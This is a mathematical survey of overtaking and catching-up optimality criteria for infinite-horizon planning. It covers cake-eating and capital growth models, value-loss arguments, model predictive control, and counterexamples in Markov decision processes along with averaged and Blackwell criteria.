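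Finally, adding the same stream to both sides leaves D_T unchanged. If the farmer also earns a wage in town that is the same under both farming plans, it doesn't affect their ranking, however it varies from year to year. A planner therefore has to estimate only the rewards that differ between plans. This requires rewards in units that add up. If an extra unit of grain is worth less to a farmer with a high wage, the planner has to include that effect when assigning the rewards. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that several economists prefer weaker assumptions about comparing utility across generations.

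### Dependence on the order of dates

Catching-up treats any two dates alike. Swapping the rewards of dates 3 and 50 changes the partial sums only from date 3 to date 49, so the old and new streams tie. They also tie after any finite number of swaps, but not always after infinitely many. Swapping date 1 with date 2, date 3 with date 4 and so on turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which ranks strictly lower. Making the same swaps in both of these streams turns each into the other, so their ranking reverses, even though rewards that shared a date before the swaps still share one afterwards.

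Other rearrangements have even larger effects. The first stream is better by 1 at infinitely many dates and worse by 1 at infinitely many others. Suppose we reorder both streams in the same way, putting two better dates before each worse one. D_T then runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, ... and goes to infinity. If we instead put two worse dates before each better one, D_T goes to minus infinity.

The problem also affects streams with finite totals. The rewards 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... total about 0.693, and the rescheduling described earlier halves that total. The stream is therefore better than a single payment of 0.5 in the original order but worse in the new one.

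Even the length of the accounting period can matter. If the planner adds up the third pair of streams only at the end of every second year, each recorded D_T is −1/2, so v is better. If the two-year periods begin a year later, each recorded D_T is 1/2, so u is better.

Whether order dependence is a fault depends on what the dates stand for. Calendar time has a fixed order, and a planner may reasonably compare plans in the order their rewards arrive. If the entries of a stream are the welfare levels of different people, it is harder to see why the order should matter. Jonsson and Voorneveld cite Luc Lauwers, Geoffrey Heal and others, who argue for treating the two alternating streams as equally good.

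### Finite-horizon efficiency

Overtaking-optimality compares a plan with every other plan at every late date, whatever states they have reached. A weaker notion compares only plans that have reached the same state. Schochetman and Smith call a plan efficient if no other plan in the same state at the end of the same period has a lower total cost or, for rewards, a higher total reward so far. They credit the idea to Halkin, and others call it finite optimality.

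Every overtaking-optimal plan is weakly overtaking-optimal, and every weakly overtaking-optimal plan is efficient. To prove the second claim, suppose a plan is not efficient, so that another plan reaches the same state in period N with a total that is better by some amount d. A third plan can follow the second up to period N and the original afterwards. From period N on, its total is always better than the original's by d, so the original is not weakly overtaking-optimal.

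Efficient plans exist under mild conditions. Suppose there are finitely many possible states and choices in each period. For every N, there are plans whose first N steps reach their state at the lowest possible cost. A plan that meets this requirement for N + 1 also meets it for N, since otherwise replacing its first N steps with a lower-cost route to the same state would lower the cost of the first N + 1. Schochetman and Smith use this nesting to show that at least one plan meets the requirement for every N. They extend the result to continuous choices under a continuity condition.

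In one of their examples, every plan is efficient but none is optimal in any of the other senses. A firm can spend 1 a year on development for as long as it likes. If it stops after k years, it pays 1/(k + 1) a year from then on. From year 1,000 onwards, stopping after 99 years has cost less in total than stopping after 9, and stopping even later eventually costs less again. So for every plan there is another whose total cost eventually becomes lower and stays lower. The plans are all efficient because firms that stop in different years never reach the same state.

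The same weakness appears in the farmer's problem. Clearing the field at once is efficient, but clearing it later, say in year 5, is not, because a farmer who cleared in year 1 also has a new field after year 5 and has earned more. Never clearing is also efficient, even though it forgoes one unit a year for ever, because the only way to still have an old field is never to have cleared it.

An efficient plan can also be overtaking-optimal if the system moves easily between states. To compare an efficient plan x with a rival y, we can build a plan that follows y for a while and then switches to the state that x has reached. Because x is efficient, it reaches that state at no greater cost than the combined plan, so x costs at most as much as y plus the cost of switching. If the switching cost can always be made as small as desired at late dates, x catches up with every rival and is overtaking-optimal.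 Schochetman and Smith show that this is possible if switching takes at most a fixed number of periods and the cost per period shrinks to zero.

A plant with steady running costs does not meet the second condition. If its costs are bounded and switching takes at most R periods, an efficient plan's total cost can exceed another plan's by up to R times the highest cost per period. Divided by T, this excess goes to zero as T grows, so the efficient plan has the lowest possible average cost but may still not be overtaking-optimal.

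## When growth models have an overtaking-optimal path, and when they do not

Efficient plans exist under mild conditions, but overtaking-optimal plans may not, even in a problem with a single resource and no production. Suppose someone divides a cake of size 1 over infinitely many dates, eating c_t at date t, so the amounts add up to at most 1. The utility at date t is u(c_t), where u is increasing and strictly concave, so each extra bite adds less utility than the one before.

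### Dividing a cake over infinitely many dates

If u(c) = √c, any plan with consumption of 0.5 at one date and 0.1 at another is not even weakly overtaking-optimal. Consuming 0.3 at both dates uses the same amount of cake and raises their combined utility from 1.023 to 1.095. Consumption at the other dates is unchanged, so the averaged plan stays 0.072 ahead from the later of the two dates onwards.

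Strict concavity gives the same result for any two unequal amounts, so only a constant plan could be optimal. Eating the same positive amount at every date eventually uses up the cake, after 1,000 dates if the amount is 0.001. The only feasible constant plan is therefore never to eat, and its cumulative utility stays u(1) − u(0) below that of eating the whole cake at the first date. Therefore, no plan is optimal, even in the weak sense.

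With a last date N, the best plan eats 1/N at every date and has a total utility of √N. As N grows, the amount eaten on any given date shrinks to zero, so the best finite plans converge to never eating, which is the worst plan. Never eating is also the only efficient plan, because eating unequal amounts gives less total utility than eating the same amount of cake in equal portions, and the only equal portion that can be eaten forever is zero. Discounting gives a sensible best plan, which eats 19% of the remaining cake at every date when γ = 0.9 and about 2% when γ = 0.99.

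There may be no optimal way to divide the cake even when total utility is bounded. If the cake has size 1 and u(c) = c/(1 + c), eating it in N equal pieces gives a total utility of N/(N + 1). This gets arbitrarily close to 1 as N grows, but no plan reaches 1.

### Putting a price on capital

Capital, unlike a cake, can produce more output. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, asked whether optimal development plans exist, whether they are unique, and whether things may have to get worse before they get better. He mainly used systems of prices to answer these questions. Gale, Brock and Lionel McKenzie developed the value-loss method, which shows how an economy can have an overtaking-optimal path even though the cake problem has none.

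Suppose capital k_t produces output 2√k_t and wears out completely within one period. The economy divides its output between consumption c_t and the next period's capital k_{t+1}, so c_t + k_{t+1} = 2√k_t. The golden-rule capital stock maximises sustainable consumption, 2√k − k, which gives k = 1 and c = 1.

Let p = u′(1), the marginal utility of consumption at the golden rule. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

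u(c_t) − u(1) ≤ p(c_t − 1).

The budget equation allows us to rewrite the bracket on the right:

c_t − 1 = 2√k_t − k_{t+1} − 1 = (k_t − k_{t+1}) − (√k_t − 1)².

Combining the two gives

u(c_t) − u(1) = p(k_t − k_{t+1}) − L_t, where L_t ≥ p(√k_t − 1)².

The term p(k_t − k_{t+1}) is the value of the capital the economy uses up during the period. The remainder, L_t, is the value loss. It is at least p(√k_t − 1)², so it is never negative and is positive whenever k_t differs from 1.

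Now add up the equation over the first T dates. Each intermediate capital stock appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If D_T is the path's total utility minus the golden rule's, then

D_T = p(k_1 − k_{T+1}) − (L_1 + ... + L_T).

Capital can't grow without bound, because an economy with more than 4 units produces less than it already has. The stock therefore never exceeds the larger of k_1 and 4, and the first term of D_T stays within fixed limits. If the losses add up to infinity, D_T falls to minus infinity. If their total is finite, L_t must shrink to zero, which forces √k_t, and so k_t, towards 1. Consumption then also approaches 1, and D_T converges to p(k_1 − 1) minus the total loss. So every path either falls behind the golden rule without limit or converges to it. Koopmans found the same two cases in continuous time.

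### Three economies with a quarter of the capital

Let u(c) be the natural logarithm of c, so that p = 1, and let the economy start with k_1 = 1/4.

An economy that saves half its output consumes 0.5, 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and so on, approaching the golden rule without ever reaching it. Its total utility ends up 1.386 below the golden rule's. Of this shortfall, 0.75 is the value of the extra capital it has built and 0.636 is value loss.

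An economy that saves 40% of its output settles at k = 0.64 and c = 0.96. It loses about 0.041 at every date, so its total deficit grows without bound.

Another economy could build capital faster by consuming 0.25 at the first date and 0.73 at the second, which brings capital to 1 by the third. It consumes 1 from then on. Its deficit is 1.698, so the economy that saves half stays ahead of it by 0.312 in the long run.

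Saving half is overtaking-optimal. For a given output, the product of consumption and next period's capital is largest when the two are equal, so c_t · k_{t+1} is at most k_t. Taking logarithms gives ln c_t ≤ ln k_t − ln k_{t+1}, and summing over the first T periods gives a total utility of at most ln k_1 − ln k_{T+1}. On any path that converges to the golden rule, ln k_{T+1} goes to zero, so the total can't exceed ln(1/4) ≈ −1.386 in the limit. The economy that saves half attains this bound, and every path that doesn't converge to the golden rule falls behind it without limit.

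### From the smallest loss to an optimal path

This example has an exact solution, but the value-loss method also proves that an optimal path exists when no formula is available. The method is to look for the path with the smallest total loss.

Such a path exists if at least one path has a finite total loss. Take a sequence of paths whose total losses approach the lowest possible value. Capital is bounded, so we can choose a subsequence along which the stock at each date converges, and the limits form a feasible path. Because losses are never negative, the limiting path's losses up to any date T are no more than the lowest possible total. Its total loss therefore equals that lowest value.

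Now compare this path with a rival that also has a finite total loss and whose capital is k′_t. The path's lead over the rival after T dates is

D_T = p(k′_{T+1} − k_{T+1}) + (the rival's losses so far − its own losses so far).

Both stocks converge to 1, so the first term goes to zero. The second term converges to a number that is at least 0, because no path has a smaller total loss. The path therefore catches up with every such rival, and its lead over any rival with infinite losses grows without limit, so the path is overtaking-optimal.

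Concavity has two roles in this argument. First, it keeps losses from being negative. Without it, a fluctuating path can keep gaining on the golden rule. Suppose u(c) = c². An economy with k = 1 can consume nothing at one date and invest all 2 units of output. At the next date it produces 2.83, sets aside 1 to restore its capital, and consumes 1.83. Its utilities are 0 and 3.34, compared with 1 and 1 at the golden rule. The economy can repeat this every two dates and gain 1.34 each time, so D_T has no upper bound.

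Concavity's second role is to create a loss whenever the stock differs from the golden-rule stock, which requires strict concavity somewhere. Here the curvature of 2√k is enough, because it produces the loss term (√k_t − 1)² even when utility is linear.

The cake satisfies the first condition but not the second. It corresponds to an economy where capital k produces exactly k, so any stock can be maintained for ever, but only with zero consumption. Every stock is therefore a golden rule. With u(c) = c/(1 + c), the price is 1 and the loss from eating c is c²/(1 + c). Never eating has a total loss of zero, the smallest possible, but leaves a cake worth 1 uneaten. Minimising the loss doesn't find the best plan because different plans end with different stocks. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, credit Gale's 1967 paper with the general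 point that, without a unique golden-rule stock, the existence of an overtaking-optimal path cannot be proved in general.

Brock and Haurie (1976), in *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon*, carried the existence results over to continuous-time control problems without discounting. Under general convexity assumptions, they proved that overtaking-optimal and weakly overtaking-optimal paths exist and that optimal paths converge to an optimal steady state. Fabbri and colleagues apply the weak version of the theorem to growth models. Its conditions are:

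- The rates at which capital can change from any given stock form a closed, bounded and convex set.
- The highest consumption available, given the stock and its rate of change, is a concave function of both.
- Prices exist at which no path has a negative value loss relative to the golden rule.
- The economy can reach the golden rule from its starting point in finite time.

A path with the smallest total loss then exists, and every such path is weakly overtaking-optimal. To get overtaking-optimality from the argument above, we also need every path with a finite loss to converge to the golden rule. If the stocks keep moving, the term p(k′ − k) can alternate between positive and negative values for ever. When the golden rule is unique, each stock still averages its golden-rule level in the long run, so this term averages zero. The path can therefore fall behind a rival again and again, but it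 can't stay behind by a fixed amount permanently.

### Why a unique golden rule is not enough

Brock showed in 1970 that a unique golden rule guarantees a weakly overtaking-optimal path. He also gave an example where staying at the golden rule is weakly overtaking-optimal but not overtaking-optimal. Bezalel Peleg pointed out in 1973 that the same example has no overtaking-optimal path at all, so Brock's existence theorem can't be strengthened without further assumptions.

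A small model shows how this happens. An economy has one unit of labour at each date. Making a machine takes one unit of labour and half a machine, and making one unit of the consumption good takes one unit of labour and one and a half machines. Machines last for one date, and utility equals consumption. The unique golden rule has 0.75 machines and consumption of 0.25.

An economy that has k_t machines and uses all its labour and machines makes 1.5 − k_t new ones. If it has 0.6 machines today, it will have 0.9 tomorrow, 0.6 the day after and so on. Its consumption alternates between 0.1 and 0.4, which averages 0.25, the same as at the golden rule. At a price of 1/2 per machine, the value loss on this path is zero.

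Suppose the economy starts at the golden rule. It can stay there, or it can make only 0.6 machines at the first date, consume 0.30 and leave a tenth of the labour idle, and then use everything from the second date onwards.

| Date | Machines | Consumption | Lead over staying at the golden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

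The alternating path is ahead by 0.05 at every odd date, so staying at the golden rule doesn't catch up with it. The alternating path doesn't catch up with the golden rule either, because it is behind by 0.10 at every even date.

No third path can catch up with both. To do so, it would have to lead the golden rule by at least 0.05 at late odd dates and be at least level with it at late even dates, apart from an arbitrarily small margin. Its leads at two successive late dates would then add up to about 0.05 or more. But its lead at any date is half of (0.75 − next date's machines), minus its losses so far. If its total loss is infinite, it falls behind without limit. If its total loss is finite, it must come ever closer to using all its labour and machines, so any two successive late stocks add up to nearly 1.5. Its leads at two successive dates then add up to at most 0 in the limit, which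 contradicts the required 0.05.

The same calculation shows why staying at the golden rule is weakly overtaking-optimal. The sum of a rival path's leads at two successive dates can't exceed 0 in the limit, so no rival path can stay ahead by a fixed amount.

Such examples are harder to build in continuous time. A single capital stock that changes continuously has to pass through the golden-rule level to get from one side of it to the other, whereas in discrete time it can jump across. Brock and Haurie conjectured that a continuous-time example would need two dimensions. Fabbri and colleagues confirmed this for growth models, using an economy with two capital goods, a consumption good and a fixed supply of labour. Each good has a single production process with fixed proportions, capital depreciates at a rate of 2/3, and utility is linear in consumption.

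The unique golden rule in their model has consumption of 2/9. If the economy starts nearby and keeps all its labour and capital in use, the two stocks circle the golden rule indefinitely, completing a cycle every 3.56 units of time. Consumption rises and falls, but its total over a full cycle is the same as at the golden rule, and the value loss along every small cycle is zero.

The proof that no overtaking-optimal path exists near the golden rule compares one of these cycles with a rival path. The rival briefly stops investing, consumes slightly more than the golden-rule amount, and then follows the cycle through the stocks it has reached. Once in every later cycle, the rival is ahead of the original by at least a fixed amount. An overtaking-optimal path would have to catch up with both, so its lead over the original, averaged over time, would be positive. But because the original has no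 value loss, a path's lead over it can never exceed the price of capital times the difference between their stocks. The stocks of the original and the supposed optimal path both average out to the golden-rule level, so this upper bound averages zero, which contradicts the positive average lead.

The example meets all the conditions listed above for the weak theorem. The model is convex, its golden rule is unique, and Fabbri and colleagues prove that the economy can reach it in finite time from any positive stocks. The example lacks a value loss that is positive away from the golden rule. With linear utility and fixed proportions, entire cycles have no loss, so a finite total loss doesn't imply convergence.

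Strictly concave utility removes the problem in the small model. If u(c) = √c, alternating between consumption of 0.1 and 0.4 gives an average utility of 0.474, compared with 0.5 at the golden rule, so the alternating path's total utility falls steadily behind.

Discounting also removes it. In the two-dimensional model, the same cycles are optimal at every small positive discount rate. At a rate of exactly zero, they are only weakly overtaking-optimal, and no overtaking-optimal path exists. A planner who computes the best path at ever smaller discount rates would see no sign of the change at zero.

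### Long horizons and the turnpike

The same accounting applies to problems with a distant final date. Trélat and Zuazua (2025) survey the turnpike principle in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*. Under this principle, which holds for a wide class of long-horizon problems, the best trajectory spends most of its time near a steady state, whatever its starting point and final conditions.

In the economy with output 2√k, logarithmic utility and k_1 = 1/4, saving half of output never leaves total utility more than 1.386 below the golden rule's. The best plan for N dates therefore can't end further behind than that. Running down all its capital can offset at most 0.25 of its losses, so they total at most 1.636. Each date when capital is below 0.81 or above 1.21 adds at least 0.01 to the losses, so there are at most 163 such dates, however long the horizon.

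This property justifies model predictive control, a common engineering method. At each step, a controller finds the best plan for the next N steps, carries out only its first action, observes the new state and plans again. The controller can run indefinitely this way without solving an infinite-horizon problem.

*Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (Schießl, Selder and colleagues, 2026) studies this method for systems with random disturbances. It uses overtaking optimality to define the best possible performance because the total cost over an infinite horizon is generally infinite. Since disturbances never stop, the system can't settle at a fixed state. The reference is instead a stationary process, in which the state keeps varying but its probability distribution stays the same.

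Their central assumption, strict dissipativity, is the value-loss inequality in another form. It requires a function of the state, called a storage function, such that

cost now − stationary cost + storage now − expected storage next

is at least a positive amount that grows with the distance from the stationary process. In the growth model, cost is minus utility and storage is p times capital, and the expression is exactly L_t. (The storage function in the paper can depend on the whole distribution of the state, so "expected" is a simplification.)

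Under this assumption and several continuity and reachability conditions, Schießl and colleagues prove that the controller is approximately overtaking optimal. After K steps, its cost exceeds that of any other policy by at most a small constant, plus K · ν(N), plus a term that vanishes as K grows. The error per step, ν(N), goes to zero as the planning horizon N grows.

For a fixed N, however, the bound grows with every step. If ν(N) were 0.001, the controller could be about 1,000 units behind after a million steps. Schießl and colleagues point out that the total cost usually grows linearly too, so the relative error stays constant. Catching-up is stricter, because a policy that loses a little at every step fails it, however small the loss. The result is therefore closer to a guarantee of near-optimal average cost than a reader might expect from its name.

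They also simulated a system with one state variable and random shocks of two sizes, running 20,000 sample paths of 150 steps with planning horizons of 3, 4 and 5. Longer horizons brought the system closer to the stationary process. Cumulative costs grew roughly linearly, at a rate that depended on the horizon, which is consistent with the error bound. They could not prove dissipativity for this cost function, so the simulation shows the predicted behaviour but does not confirm that this assumption holds.

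### Harvesting a resource that grows at random

Helmes, Stockbridge and Zhu (2026), in *Long-Term Average Impulse and Singular Control of a Growth Model*, apply the criterion to a manager who harvests a resource, such as a forest, whose stock grows at random. The manager earns a running income that depends on the stock, for example from carbon credits, and a price for each unit harvested. Each harvest also has a fixed cost, so harvesting continuously would be unprofitable. The best policy for the long-run average is a threshold policy, in which the manager waits until the stock reaches a level y, cuts it down to a level w, and repeats.

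Many policies have infinite total expected reward, so Helmes and colleagues subtract a benchmark that grows at a constant rate λ. As with Ramsey's bliss, only one reference level works, here the best long-run average, F*. With λ = F*, and under a condition on how the stock behaves near its lower boundary, the remainder for the best threshold policy converges to a finite number that depends on the initial stock.

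Helmes and colleagues then show that the best threshold policy is overtaking-optimal among threshold policies. Because the best pair of thresholds is unique, any other pair has a lower long-run average and falls behind by an amount that grows in proportion to time. Within this class, the overtaking criterion therefore selects the same policy as the long-run average.

Rival policies that have the same long-run average but are not threshold policies are harder to deal with. Such a policy might get ahead by selling some of the stock and then holding a less valuable stock on average, much as an economy can run down its capital to get ahead of the golden rule. For the wider class of policies that lead to a stationary distribution of the stock, Helmes and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the remainder. They leave open whether any policy attains the bound and whether the best threshold policy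 is still optimal in that class.

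## Overtaking in finite Markov decision processes, and the averaged criteria that repair it

In the growth models, no overtaking-optimal path existed when an economy could circle its golden rule without losing value. A Markov decision process with three states and a single choice can also lack an overtaking-optimal policy. Denardo and Miller (1968) gave such an example in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, and Jonsson uses a variation of it.

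### One choice between two alternating streams

The system starts in state s₁, where the planner chooses A or B. A pays 2 and leads to state s₂, while B pays c and leads to state s₃. After that the system alternates between s₂ and s₃ whatever the planner does. Each move from s₂ to s₃ pays 0, and each move back pays 2. The two streams are

A: u = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...)

B: v = (c, 2, 0, 2, ...)

so B's stream is A's stream delayed by one date, with c inserted at the start. Apart from its scale, this is the pair of alternating streams that catching-up could not rank earlier.

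A's total reward minus B's after T dates, D_T, is 2 − c when T is odd and −c when T is even. If 0 < c < 2, D_T changes sign at every date, so neither option catches up with the other. Randomising does not help, because A's lead over a policy that picks A with probability q < 1 is (1 − q) · D_T, which also keeps changing sign. So no overtaking-optimal policy exists for these values of c.

A planner who knows the last date chooses A if the number of dates is odd and B if it is even. Without a last date, the planner can't use this rule. The gain doesn't distinguish the options either, because it is 1 for both whatever c is.

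### Aperiodic models fail too

The alternation in this example comes from a periodic chain, one that can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps (here two). If every stationary policy produces an aperiodic chain, the expected reward converges to the gain exponentially fast. For two stationary policies with the same gain, D_T then converges to a finite number, so catching-up ranks them. Policies that depend on the date can still cause oscillation.

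For example, suppose a player must buy one lottery ticket at every date except when collecting a prize. A cheap ticket costs 1/4 and wins with probability 1/4. An expensive ticket costs 1/2 and wins with probability 1/2. The prize is 1, and the player collects it at the next date. Both tickets are fair bets, so the player's expected total after T dates is −p_T, where p_T is the probability that the player has won a prize and not yet collected it. The player therefore wants p_T to be small. Buying the cheap ticket at the next date gives p_{T+1} = (1 − p_T)/4, and buying the expensive one gives p_{T+1} = (1 − p_T)/2.

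In the long run, a player who always buys cheap tickets has p = 1/5, and one who always buys expensive tickets has p = 1/3. Always buying cheap therefore beats always buying expensive, and it also beats every fixed way of randomising between the two. For a player who alternates, p is 1/7 after each cheap purchase and 3/7 after each expensive one in the long run. This player is ahead of the one who always buys cheap by 1/5 − 1/7, about 0.057, at every second date forever, and behind by about 0.229 at the dates in between.

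No policy catches up with every alternating player. One such player buys cheap tickets at odd dates and another at even dates, so a policy that caught up with both would need p to be at most about 1/7 at every late date. But if p is at most 1/7 at one date, it is at least (6/7)/4 = 3/14 at the next, which is more than 1/7.

Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, credit Brown with an aperiodic model that has the same two features: no policy of any kind is overtaking-optimal, but one stationary policy is strongly overtaking-optimal within the stationary class. Brown (1965), in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming*, gives a related example for finite horizons, in which the only optimal policy alternates forever between two decision rules, counting back from the last date. The lottery player with a known last date behaves in the same way. The best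 plan is to buy a cheap ticket at the last date, an expensive one at the date before, a cheap one before that, and so on, because an expensive ticket makes the player more likely to spend the next date collecting a prize instead of paying for a ticket.

Brown also proved that some stationary policy stays within a constant of the finite-horizon optimum, however long the horizon. In the lottery, always buying cheap never falls more than 0.0625 short of that optimum. So when a finite MDP has no overtaking optimal policy, good policies still exist, but the small differences between them never settle in favour of one.

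Nowak and Vega-Amaya went further with an aperiodic model in which the chain approaches its long-run behaviour at a geometric rate, but no policy is strongly overtaking optimal even when compared only with stationary policies. In a finite model, such a failure can occur only under a criterion that does not allow for vanishing deficits, like von Weizsäcker's, because D_T converges and catching-up therefore always ranks stationary policies.

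A small example shows how the strict test can fail. States y and z give rewards 1 and 0. From either state, the system moves to the other with probability 3/4 and stays with probability 1/4. At the first date the planner can receive 0 and go to y, or receive 2/3 and go to z. The first option's lead in expected total reward is −2/3, 1/3, −1/6, 1/12 and so on, halving and changing sign at each date. Neither option stays ahead from any date on. The lead shrinks to 0, so the two options tie under catching-up and both are overtaking-optimal.

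### Plans that no rival beats for good

If no plan is at least as good as every other, a planner might accept one that no other plan permanently stays ahead of. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, call a strategy sporadic overtaking optimal if no rival has a strictly larger expected total at every date from some date on. This is slightly stricter than weak overtaking optimality, which allows a rival to stay ahead forever as long as its lead shrinks to zero. In the three-state example, A and B are both sporadic overtaking optimal for every c between 0 and 2, since each is ahead at every second date.

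Flesch and colleagues prove that every finite MDP with deterministic transitions has a stationary strategy with this property when strategies may not randomise. They also show that every Blackwell-optimal strategy in a deterministic MDP is sporadic overtaking optimal. A strategy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some rival stays ahead of a Blackwell-optimal strategy for good. Subtracting the gain from all rewards makes the best long-run average 0. In a deterministic model, each plan keeps returning to states it has visited before, and what it earns between two visits to the same state comes from going round loops. Every loop on the rival's path has a total of 0 or less. The model has finitely many loops, so a loop with a negative total loses at least some fixed amount. The rival's lead therefore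 cannot shrink towards 0 in ever smaller steps, so it either disappears, which contradicts the assumption, or stays above some positive number μ. But if the rival is ahead by at least μ at every late date, its discounted total is larger once γ is close enough to 1, so the original strategy was not Blackwell-optimal.

The converse is false. If a planner can choose between (0, 0, 0, ...) and (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), the stream of zeros is sporadic overtaking optimal, because the two cumulative totals are equal at every second date. It is not Blackwell-optimal, because the alternating stream has a positive discounted total for every γ.

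The existence result fails when transitions are random. For example, suppose a player may take a payment of 1 once, at any date, and must repay it at a random later date. After a grace period, the chance that the debt is still outstanding halves at every date. The player's expected total equals that chance, so it is positive but shrinking. Taking the payment one date later doubles the expected total at every sufficiently late date, and never taking it leaves the total at 0. So for every plan, there is another with a higher expected total from some date on.

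Randomised strategies cause the same trouble even when transitions are deterministic. Suppose the player can take 1 once and must return it at the next date. Any fixed plan ends with a total of 0. A player who waits with probability p at each date, where 0 < p < 1, and otherwise takes the money has an expected total of p^(T−1) · (1 − p) after T dates, which is always positive. A higher p eventually gives a larger expected total than a lower one, and there is no highest p below 1.

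In both counterexamples all the leads shrink to 0, so every pair of plans ties under catching-up and every plan is overtaking-optimal. These examples are a good reason to ignore leads that vanish, but they don't show that the planner faces a hard choice.

### Reaching a target as surely as possible

Vanishing leads also explain a disagreement between overtaking and discounting. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) studies a planner whose only aim is to reach a target state. One strategy overtakes another if, for every sufficiently long horizon, it is strictly more likely to reach the target within that horizon.

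In their example the planner has two options at the start. With option a, the chance of reaching the target is q at every step. With option b, it is 1/2 at the first step and p at every later step. With their values p = 0.1 and q = 0.11, the probability of not having reached the target after n steps is 0.89ⁿ under a and 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ under b. Option b is ahead for the first 52 steps and a is ahead from the 53rd step on, so a overtakes b.

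Option b is better by almost any other measure. It takes 6 steps on average, compared with 9.1 for a. If the planner receives 1 on arrival and discounts it, b is worth more for every γ close to 1 and, with these numbers, for every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, b is worth about 0.945 and a about 0.916. So no discount factor leads the planner to the overtaking-optimal option.

Both options reach the target with probability 1, so a one-off reward of 1 on arrival gives them the same total, and they tie under catching-up. The strict comparison depends only on the runs that have still failed after 52 steps, about one in 430. It compares how fast the probability of failure shrinks, which is multiplied by 0.89 under one option and 0.90 under the other at each step. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use this to prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a joint density, some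 deterministic stationary strategy overtakes every other stationary strategy. In specially built models, however, no overtaking-optimal strategy exists, again because randomising can always give the planner a slightly larger lead that still shrinks to zero.

Option a makes sense for a planner who has a fixed deadline more than 52 steps away and gains nothing from arriving early. Anyone else seems to have little reason to accept three extra steps on average to improve the odds in one run in several hundred.

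### Expected totals and individual runs

So far D_T has compared expected totals, but a planner might instead want to be ahead on almost every sample path. Leizarowitz (1996), in *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, applies the overtaking criterion to expected costs and to individual sample paths. For finite state spaces, he derives both sufficient and necessary conditions for overtaking optimality.

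The two versions can give very different answers. Flesch and colleagues describe a player who can bet 1 on a fair coin as often as they like. The strategy σ_n bets until the player is n ahead and then stops. While the betting lasts, the player's wealth is a symmetric random walk, which reaches any given level with probability 1. On almost every run, σ₂ ends up ahead of σ₁, σ₃ ahead of σ₂, and so on, so no strategy is best. But every bet is fair, so the expected total of each strategy is 0 at every date and all of them tie. At any given date, the runs that have not yet reached n include losses large enough to offset all the winnings.

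Randomness can also hide a real advantage. Suppose two fields each yield 1 or 3 every year with equal probability, independently of each other, and the first field yields an extra 5 in the first year. The first field's expected total is always 5 higher. On an actual run, the difference between the two totals is 5 plus a random walk that eventually exceeds any bound in both directions, so each field falls far behind the other infinitely often. A difference in gain would show up on almost every run, because it grows in proportion to T while the random fluctuations grow only about as fast as √T. But the fluctuations eventually exceed any fixed advantage, so requiring a plan to be ahead on almost every run tends to miss the finite differences that overtaking was meant to capture. The averaged criteria below all use expected totals.

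### Averaging the lead

Arthur Veinott proposed a repair in 1966. If D_T keeps swinging between two values, the planner can look at its average. Under the average-overtaking criterion, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

(D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_T)/T

is at least 0. In the three-state example, this average is exactly 1 − c when T is even and 1 − c + 1/T when T is odd, so it converges to 1 − c. Option A is better if c is below 1, B is better if c is above 1, and the two tie at c = 1.

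Another repair starts from discounting. Under 1-optimality, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of the discounted difference

(u_1 − v_1) + γ(u_2 − v_2) + γ²(u_3 − v_3) + ...

is at least 0 as γ approaches 1. In the example, B's discounted total is c plus γ times A's, and A's is 2/(1 − γ²). The difference is therefore 2/(1 + γ) − c. At γ = 0.9 it is about 1.053 − c, at γ = 0.99 about 1.005 − c, and in the limit 1 − c. The verdict is the same as with average overtaking. The names in this area vary. Jonsson reports that David Blackwell called 1-optimality "near optimality" and that others call it 0-discount optimality or bias optimality.

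Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted ones. The criterion now named after him requires a policy to have the largest discounted total for every γ sufficiently close to 1, rather than taking the limit of the difference. In the example, it selects the same policy as the other two criteria when c ≠ 1. At c = 1 the discounted difference is 2/(1 + γ) − 1 = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the policies tie under 1-optimality, but it is positive at every γ below 1, so only A is Blackwell-optimal.

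| c | Catching-up | Average overtaking and 1-optimality | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Incomparable | A | A |
| 1 | Incomparable | Tie | A |
| 1.5 | Incomparable | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | B |

Blackwell optimality breaks the tie at c = 1 in favor of A only because A's rewards come earlier. For the same reason, it ranks a single reward of 1 at the first date above the same reward at the second date, since 1 is larger than γ for every γ below 1. A planner with no time preference has no reason to accept this and should treat A and B as equally good. Blackwell optimality never overrules the gain or the bias, so its preference for early rewards matters only when both are tied.

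The averaged criteria amount to comparing plans at a random last date. The average of D_1, ..., D_T is A's expected lead if the process ends at a date chosen uniformly from the first T. The discounted difference is A's expected lead if the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each date. Both criteria then let the end date recede to infinity. In the example, A's lead is 2 − c after odd dates and −c after even ones, so its expected lead in the limit is 1 − c. This is a reasonable way to treat a long and unknown horizon, but it is wrong for a planner who knows that the process will end on an even date. With c = 0.9, A leads by 1.1 after odd dates and trails by 0.9 after even ones, so that planner should choose B, although both averages favour A.

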